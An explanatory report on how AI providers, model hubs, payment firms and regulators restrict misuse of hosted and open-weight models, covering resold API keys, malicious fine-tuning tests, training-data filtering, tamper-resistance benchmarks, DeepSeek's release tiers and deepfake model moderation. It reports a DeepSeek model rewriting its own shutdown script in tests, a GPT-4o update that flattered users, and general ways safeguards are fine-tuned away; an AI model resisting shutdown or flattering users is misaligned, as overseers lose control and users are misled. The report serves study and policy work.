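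Stolen and resold access shortens the time it takes to replace a closed account. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which thieves collect API keys and login sessions, often from code or apps where customers have exposed them by accident. Brokers sell these to fraudulent resellers, who use each one until it runs out and then switch to another. The provider can cancel a key, but the reseller's customers may hardly notice. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details.

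Resold access also undermines checks on who the customer is, because a provider that knows a key's owner well may still know nothing about the person using it. Safety identifiers offer little help, since a thief has no reason to attach accurate ones. The legitimate owner can help by protecting the key and watching for unexpected use. If someone suddenly uses a tutoring company's account to scan government networks, the provider has good grounds to suspend the key before investigating.

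On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." It found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, that the software was noisy enough to detect easily, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

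The agency's statement does not separate attacks that used resold access from those that used open models, but the difference matters for enforcement. A provider can at least keep canceling stolen keys and try to shorten the time each one works, but it has no account to close when attackers run an open model on their own machines.

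## What can a developer restrict before it publishes a model's weights?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its filters and monitors remain on its own servers, so they don't cover copies that other people download and run. In November 2026 the AI safety organization Concordia AI published tests of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with and without DeepSeek's filters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them.

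A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable it. Whether a harmful request succeeds then depends only on what the model itself will answer, and other people can change that. The developer also cannot take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

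The developer has to act before it publishes the weights. It can test how dangerous the model could become if others modified it, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to resist changes. If none of that is enough, the developer can keep the weights private.

### Testing the worst case

A standard safety test examines a model as its developer built it. With open weights, the developer also needs to know about the most dangerous model that someone else could make from it:

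worst-case ability = highest score on a dangerous task, over every way of retraining the model

Testers can't try every way of customizing a model, so the score they reach is only a lower bound on what a customized version could do. If they don't try hard enough, the model will look safer than it is.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this approach malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

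Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below "High", the danger threshold in its safety framework. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and concluded that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public but did not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

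The comparison with o3 measures how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, while the comparison with open models measures how much danger publishing it would add. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If a more dangerous model is already free to download, publishing a second one may add little danger even though both are above the threshold. But a model well below the threshold may still be the most capable one that criminals can get.

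### What METR's review changed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's method before the final experiments. It read an early draft of the paper and saw results from a trial on o4-mini, then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

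Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so whether a model counted as High could depend heavily on that test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data that more closely resembled the test.

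METR also asked OpenAI to distinguish refusals from a lack of ability, since someone can remove refusals without teaching the model anything new. OpenAI added results for a version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considers the sixth only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

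The review was also less independent than an ideal outside audit. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI's study assumes an adversary with limited resources, but METR notes that a biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. The start-up might have more data and a larger budget than OpenAI used in its experiments. Testing before release gives a developer little protection against this, because the developer can't predict what others will later build on its model.

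### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing a model's refusals achieves less if the model never learned anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by filtering the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design, and the main difference was how much biology the researchers had removed. Their filter had two stages:

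1. A program searched each document for terms from a list, which the researchers had compiled from 24,453 documents about biology that could be misused. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed. This cheap check cleared more than 90% of documents.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each one was to contain unwanted material. The researchers had trained it on nearly 200,000 examples, some of them labeled by experts. It removed documents that scored above a threshold.

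The second stage took about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. In the last part of training, which used more specialized and instructive material, the word list alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. The second stage reduced this to 4.96%, so nearly half of the documents that the list flagged were apparently harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which cover harmless knowledge related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored much lower than unfiltered ones, and their other abilities did not decline. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining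 had withstood.

For comparison, six training steps on harmful examples removed most of Llama 2's refusals in experiments by Qi and colleagues. A few examples can change whether a model refuses, but teaching it a body of scientific knowledge takes much more training. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text in the original training run. A well-funded group could train on far more text and might succeed.

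The filter also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, which requires no change to the weights. None of the defenses in the study withstood retraining combined with such information.

### Where filtering has worked less well

Casper and colleagues report mixed results from other attempts. Filtering has significantly reduced models' knowledge of risky biology in more than one study, but OpenAI's filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Developers seldom disclose how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering, which makes the difference hard to explain. Filtering seems to provide lasting protection when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets toxic language, willingness to answer harmful requests, or narrow scientific topics.

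Filtering may also work less well on larger models, which can learn from fewer examples and so might pick up a dangerous topic from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues consider this an open question. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small even for 2025, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the four-option biology questions.

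Hacking is particularly hard to restrict because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tried to remove some hacking knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training.

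As Moonshot increased this extra training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the announcement (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in a general dataset used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

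It then tested whether the model could write working attacks against recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each. The table shows the results reported in Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
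| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. An attacker would fail on 19% of tasks with the released version, twice the 9.5% with the unreleased one, but would still succeed on about four out of five.

Even that reduction is uncertain. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), so the test may contain as few as 21 tasks. If so, the cuts may have lowered the model's score by only two tasks, a difference that chance could produce. Similarly, NIST, the US standards agency, gave its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models because it had used only one benchmark, with 41 tasks.

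There are at least two possible reasons why Moonshot's cuts did so much less than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot made them late, after the base model had already learned whatever its pretraining data contained. Moonshot also kept the coding tasks, and the model may have relearned much of the skill from those. If the second reason is the main one, earlier filtering would not help much either, unless a developer were willing to publish a model that was worse at programming.

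The 81% score is also for the model as Moonshot built it. The reasoning in OpenAI's gpt-oss study implies that it is a lower bound, because someone who downloads the weights can train the model on the security material that Moonshot removed.

### Building resistance into the weights

Instead of removing knowledge, a developer can train a model so that its refusals survive later changes. Unlike the training defenses on hosted services, this tamper resistance has to be in the weights before anyone downloads them.

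Researchers have proposed dozens of such defenses but tested them in different ways, and the tests have often been too easy. Developers of defenses have reported that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best ones last several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test built to settle such disagreements.

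They examined 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, some of which imitate an honest user's accidental damage. For every pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the worst result:

harmfulness = highest StrongREJECT score over the 40 settings, provided that MMLU-Pro score after ≥ 0.9 × MMLU-Pro score before

StrongREJECT rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply and are specific and convincing. MMLU-Pro is a test of knowledge and reasoning. The condition excludes models that will answer anything but have lost too much ability to be much help. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to allow a 20% loss of ability, the harmfulness scores rose further.

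For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving the model's abilities. Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially hardened, and their results can be set beside earlier findings:

- **Circuit breakers**, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful requests, had come out best in an earlier comparison of tamper resistance. In TamperBench the worst-case score still exceeded 0.74, and so did the score for CRL, an extension of the same idea.
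- **LAT** trains a model while disturbing its internal activity. Earlier work had found that it modestly improved other defenses. Its worst-case score was above 0.74.
- **TAR** rehearses attacks during training. Earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable. It did not hold in TamperBench either.
- **ReFAT** simulates the removal of refusals during training, and its worst-case score also exceeded 0.74.

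A defense that does badly on the worst-case score might still make tampering slower or more expensive. Hossain and colleagues therefore also average the scores over the malicious kinds of tampering, which gives an idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do. Casper and colleagues argue that a defense can only make tampering harder, because enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard.

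Once a model's weights are open, only one person has to remove its safeguards, because that person can publish the altered copy for everyone else to download. A defense that stops 99 of 100 people from altering the model may therefore do little to limit how many people use an altered version. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

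More safety training does not reliably make a model harder to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues compared base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with versions that had received further training, including training to follow instructions. The further-trained versions resisted tampering better than the base models in one family and worse in the other.

These results count against defenses that rely on refusals. They are much less informative about filtered training data, which Hossain and colleagues did not test, though TamperBench can be used to evaluate it. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* came from the team that built the filter, and outside tests have weakened other claims, so outside researchers should test this one too.

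### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

If a model is too dangerous to publish and the developer can't fix it, the developer can still withhold the weights. DeepSeek used to say it released all of its models' weights under the MIT License, which lets people use and modify them freely. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy that allows it to withhold some of them.

DeepSeek now approves each model separately for its hosted service and for publication, so a model approved for its website may not be approved for download. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. For each, evaluators consider what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections would reduce the risk enough. They must test any candidate for publication with the service's filters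 switched off, because filters can make a model look safer. In Concordia AI's tests, the model looked less than a third as likely to interfere with its shutdown with filters on than it did without them.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and leading closed ones, and assigns it to one of three tiers. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek does this separately for each risk, regardless of the model's overall ranking. A model that is mediocre overall could therefore be in the top tier for biology.

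| Tier | The model's level for a given risk | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
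| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's red line is a level of risk it will not accept, and its safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk left after its precautions. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers precautions that keep working after the weights are published, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. This preference favors filtering the training data over running filters on a server.

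A phased release could work like Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot offered the model through its own apps and API from October 23, with the weights due by November 4. Before publishing the weights, a developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its mind, though twelve days is a short time in which to notice a problem.

### How the tiers would sort a real model

Moonshot's test results show how the comparison might work. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, solved 85.7% of the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% as released and 90.5% without Moonshot's cuts. If DeepSeek V4.1-Flash were the strongest open model and this were the only cyberattack test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be L1 as released and at least L2 without the cuts. A modest reduction in ability could therefore spare a developer the red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

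If the test has 21 tasks, the released version was one task short of matching V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's evaluators can consider evidence beyond this result, because the policy relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits. This also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether DeepSeek has applied its rules correctly. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the most capable models.

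Relative standards also become more permissive over time. Once DeepSeek publishes an L2 model, that model may be the strongest open one, in which case any later model slightly below it is L1. If several developers follow the same rule, each can publish something a little more dangerous than the last. DeepSeek requires its evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which might reveal this drift. The red lines could stop the drift, but only for models in L2 and L3.

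Moonshot defends its release with a relative standard too. It does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the closed models are safe. The provider of an equally capable closed model monitors its use and can suspend users, but the Kimi weights come with neither protection.

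### Who approves a release

DeepSeek's new AI ethics committee must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases.

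Separating the teams makes it harder for someone with a launch deadline to influence the test results. But everyone with a guaranteed seat on the committee works for DeepSeek, which benefits from releasing popular models, and no outsider has the power to stop a release. In the gpt-oss review, METR was an outside organization, but it could comment only on the method and had no say in the release.

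### The case for publishing anyway

DeepSeek remains committed to publishing weights and argues that this has safety benefits. Outside researchers can inspect an open model and check how it behaves, which they can do only in limited ways through an API. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Much of the research on protecting fine-tuned models also depends on open weights. Antibody, Surgery and TamperBench were tested on models such as Llama and Qwen.

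The second benefit is to defenders. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines to look for security flaws, without sending its code or records to another company. DeepSeek adds that customizable defenses make society less dependent on any single system that might fail. Moonshot similarly argues that volunteers could now use a capable model to check old software, which seldom gets a security review.

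Attackers can use the same published models as defenders, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in November 2026. Whether publication helps defenders more depends on how fast they act. A company that scans its code and fixes the flaws within a week may benefit more than attackers do, but one that takes a year to install updates probably won't. The argument that publication helps defenders is weaker for biological weapons, since a better vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software fix.

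Withholding weights could give defenders more time, though perhaps not much. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that recent open models performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If DeepSeek holds back an L3 model, another developer may publish one of similar ability within months. In the meantime, DeepSeek can offer the model through its own website and API, where its filters work and it can close the accounts of people who misuse it.

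## Who can police customized models once the weights are public?

A developer cannot monitor copies of its published weights, but many people who want a modified version download a ready-made one from a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. Hubs can remove files, and payment firms can force a hub to change its rules within days. Both have had more visible effect than developers' licenses, though neither can control copies that people have already downloaded.

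| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public listings and products that use its model | License violations by people it can identify, mainly businesses | Anonymous users and private copies |
| Model hub | Files, descriptions, tags, download counts and uploaders' accounts | Downloads from its own site | Copies on other sites and home computers |
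| Company that runs models for others | Requests and replies | Single requests, accounts or whole models | Models that run anywhere else |
| Payment firm | What a site sells and to whom | The site's card income | Free downloads |
| Court or regulator | Evidence from victims, police and companies | Conduct by people and firms it can identify and has power over | Files that others have already copied |

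### What a license forbids

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to the company's model weights and any modified version. Anyone who downloads the weights agrees to it. Prohibited uses include biological weapons, malicious code, scams, and realistic intimate images of real people without their explicit consent. A business that builds a product on the weights is also responsible for its users' compliance. The fake bank help desk would break the rules on fraud and impersonation.

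The policy also forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" safety measures in the model. Because the same sentence goes on to mention prohibited conduct and content, it could be read as banning either every removal of safeguards or only removal for a prohibited purpose. A researcher who removes a model's refusals in order to study them would break the policy only under the first reading.

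The policy lists no penalties and gives only a contact for reporting incidents. The company can suspend a violator's Tinker account, but if the violator has downloaded the weights, the company would have to identify the person and then presumably threaten to sue.

Many open models come with far fewer conditions. The MIT License, which DeepSeek has used, essentially requires only that copies keep the copyright and license notice. Someone who removes the refusals from an MIT-licensed model and publishes the result has not broken the license, so the developer has no license term to enforce against them.

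Even restrictive licenses had little enforcement in 2024, when Klyman examined the policies of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. No court case had tested whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licenses for open models, and few people were paid to enforce them. Klyman still expected written rules to have some effect, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy.

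That effect is hard to see among people who make explicit videos. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares ten families of open video models. The license for one of them, Stable Video Diffusion, prohibits nonconsensual intimate imagery in two sections. Yet the model received 45.5% of the search hits for all ten in three Reddit communities devoted to explicit content, compared with 24.0% in three ordinary ones. Explicit videos are not necessarily nonconsensual, and search hits are a rough measure of use, so these figures do not show how often people broke the license.

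Developers have more influence over companies than over individuals. Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, banned sexually explicit uses from July 31, 2025. Civitai, a large hub for image models, withdrew Stability's core models from its own image generator a day earlier, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). It did so to comply with the new rule, rather than because Stability had punished it for a violation. Civitai had a business to protect, whereas someone running Stable Diffusion at home could ignore the change.

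### How hubs moderated models of real people

In early 2025, Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. An uploader could therefore share such a model and still comply by choosing non-sexual example pictures. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind, had a stricter rule against content published without the consent of the people it represented, but it relied heavily on users to report violations.

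In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt measured how many such models were public. They first collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" and found 34,439 models with 14,908,183 downloads since November 2022, an average of about 433 each. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one of these models, while one account had uploaded 975.

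They then looked more closely at 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on both hubs, leaving out those with few downloads. They read the names and descriptions and labeled by hand each model whose maker intended it to depict an identifiable person.

| Hub | Models examined | Made to depict identifiable people |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 (3.8%) |

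About 96% of these models depicted women. The two hubs' percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample included only LoRA adapters, the format that most makers of such models use.

The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell how many of the models produced sexual content. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but they had a reason to leave such tags out. Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of images, since someone who downloads a model once might make thousands of images or none.

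Civitai did better when it checked models before publishing them. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found none designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. But *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a later and broader search, put 1,105 models from eight hubs in a category for minors in sexual contexts, which was not limited to photorealistic images.

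### How payment firms changed Civitai's rules

In April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people, and made that material harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from payment processors.

Civitai lost its card processor despite the changes. In May, the site announced it would pause card payments from May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users would be unable to buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

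On May 22, Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, including innocuous ones. According to Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), the company had to impose the ban that week to continue talks with specialist payment firms. Civitai also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images that President Trump had signed three days earlier. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also lists the outlet's own reporting among the pressures on Civitai.

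The models had been accumulating for two and a half years, but a threat to Civitai's income brought a ban within days. A payment firm's main sanction applies to the whole site, however, which encourages broad rules. Civitai's ban covered even fan art of a film character if the picture resembled the actor. Another hub, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted both pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment firms would have much less influence over a site that gives files away and takes no card payments.

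### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted their models, and users organized to save what they could. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, though the two sets may not match exactly. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

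Wang and colleagues studied copying on a larger scale. On eight hubs, they found 23,947 models that their makers advertised for purposes that at least one hub prohibits or restricts. About three-quarters were for sexual content. More than a third were for imitating protected characters or other intellectual property, so the total includes many models that few people would call dangerous.

One of the eight hubs is an archive that links to copies on other sites and publishes no content rules. It held 61.9% of the models in the study that appeared in April 2025. Nearly four-fifths of those arrived from Civitai on April 24, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but it looks more like a backup, because the number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

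By the time of the study, Civitai had removed 997 (12%) of the archive's 8,318 models from its own site, but all 997 were still available on the archive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a much higher share among explicit models that people recommended on a 4chan message board, nearly all of them through a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them. A higher share is to be expected there, because people have more reason to link to an archive when the original page is gone.

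A banned model may still be available elsewhere but have lost most of its users. Suppose a model had 1,000 downloads a month on Civitai and its archived copy has 200. A survey that checked only whether copies still existed would count the ban as a failure, even though it had prevented up to 800 downloads a month. None of these studies tracked downloads of the same models before and after the ban, so they cannot show how many users switched to the archived copies.

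Banning models of particular people may also matter less than it used to. Current tools can often work from a single photograph, and when they do, there is no model of the victim for a hub to find and remove. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos on the board over 41 days in early 2026, and private individuals were the targets in 55.8% of them.

### How many models with their safeguards removed are public?

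The models above were mostly adapted to produce particular images. For language models, the nearest equivalent is a version altered to stop refusing harmful requests. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 of these on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each altered model, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

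Production rose from about 89 originals a month to 338 after a new tool automated the work in late 2025. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the search results and did not check the sorting against human judgments, so the totals are approximate.

Other counts differ because they include different things. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags for removed safeguards in July 2026. According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,000 models with the help of machine learning. All three figures are in the thousands, but none measures how often people download the models.

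On Civitai, the 10,678 image models that Wang and colleagues identified averaged 1,549 downloads each, about 16.5 million in total. Entries on the archive averaged 23,023 downloads, but the archive links to files elsewhere, so its figures may include downloads already counted by other sites. On Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues found about 703,000 downloads a month for explicit versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux.

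10a Labs also looked at what people build with language models that no longer refuse. It classified 411 (25%) of 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub as explicitly malicious, with aims such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes.

That ambiguity makes moderation difficult even when the models are easy to find. Hugging Face can search for the tags as easily as anyone else, but it has to decide whether to delete a model just because its refusals have been removed, or only if the uploader also promotes a harmful use. It removed one model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, as Stokel-Walker reports, while many others stayed up.

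### What a company can see when it runs the model

Hugging Face also runs some models on its own servers through a feature called Spaces, which lets people try them in a web browser. So the company could check requests and results there.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. They also gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces a single plain request to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

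They then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were to undress or sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The researchers had not advertised the Spaces as sexual tools. They could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The code they examined also would not have shown any checks elsewhere in Hugging Face's systems.

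Hugging Face reportedly responded that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. Senator Margaret Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked the company in a letter to explain the specific limitations and say whether it had tried. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

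Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces by different authors, so a universal filter would be harder for it to build than for a company with one model. But it could start with the most popular image editors, where a few checks would cover a large share of use.

Commercial hosts can also police customized models. Wang and colleagues found that 3,930 of the models they studied were available through two companies that run image models for paying developers. These companies could filter requests or drop a model without its maker's help.

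Some hosts do not want to police customized models. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a language model with its refusals removed and sells access to it. Other people then made 73 repackaged versions, so shutting down the company's service would no longer remove the model from circulation.

### What laws and courts add

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. It also requires websites and apps to set up a process for removing such images, as Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) explain in *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to act on a valid request, according to *Reminder*, a notice from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association.

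These rules apply more directly to images than to models. A victim can demand that a site remove a picture, but the model that produced it may be on another site, under a name unrelated to the victim.

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems designed to create intimate images of people without their consent, along with systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) asks who will enforce the ban and how likely it is to succeed. A regulator can fine an identifiable company, but it can do little about an anonymous uploader until someone identifies the person. The duties of people who modify models are a separate legal question.

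### The case for acting where people get models

Those who want hubs to do more can point out that a few accounts supply most of the copies. More than 1,000 people or groups had removed safeguards from language models and published the results, but three accounts on Hugging Face made 52% of the compressed copies. Among applications, 43% had instructions that mentioned one popular registry that makes models easy to install, while 14% had instructions that mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025 as that registry matured, months before the surge in altered models. This suggests that convenience affects use more than the number of available models does.

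Kamachee and colleagues argue on similar grounds that making misuse harder reduces it, even when it can't be prevented, and that safeguards are still useful after one unsafe model is public. Their best example is Stable Diffusion 2, for which Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data. Users could have trained the model further to restore this content, but few did. Civitai had only 186 versions of Stable Diffusion 2 with explicit tags, compared with 37,075 for the first generation.

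But many users preferred other models. Stable Diffusion XL, a later release from the same company, had 19,015 explicit versions. The filter made one model less useful for explicit images, but these counts do not show that people made fewer of them overall. A hub's ban could have the same weakness if other hubs keep similar models.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose that hubs share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, so that each hub can learn what the others have banned. This would help less against altered copies than exact ones, and archives could choose not to take part. Hugging Face has since removed the profile and models of one of the three accounts that made most of the compressed copies. That account had published 936 of them, and 10a Labs reports that copies of its work still circulate.

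The timing of a removal matters even if every hub cooperates. A hub that blocks a model at upload prevents anyone from downloading it there. If the hub waits until the model has had 433 downloads, the average that Hawkins and colleagues found, several hundred people may already have a copy. They can run it offline, where no hub, host or payment firm will see what they make, and any of them can upload it again.

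## What do restriction and enforcement cost legitimate users, and who gets to decide?

A mistaken restriction usually blocks a customer's project, while a mistaken ban can shut down a product that people already use. Enforcement also requires the provider to monitor far more private activity. But a banned customer can usually appeal, whereas someone who wants a withdrawn feature has no decision to appeal. The provider writes the rules under both approaches, and European law seldom treats the people who modify a model as responsible for it.

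| Test | Restricting in advance | Enforcing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets blocked by mistake | Customers with unusual but harmless data, and honest customers who don't meet an admission rule | Customers who look like violators, and businesses with one bad user |
| What reasons they get | Often a category or a general message | Sometimes details, sometimes only "policy violation" |
| How they can appeal | Resubmit the job or ask support | A form or an email, which the same company reviews |
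| What the provider watches | The training file and the finished model's test answers | Requests and replies for as long as the product runs |
| Who writes the rules | The provider | The provider |

### Training data that providers rejected

The Microsoft customer whose training job failed over violent examples could not simply delete them because, as Ayala explained, the classifier depended on them. People who build tools to detect violence or abuse are among the most likely to run into this problem, since their data has to contain what they want to detect.

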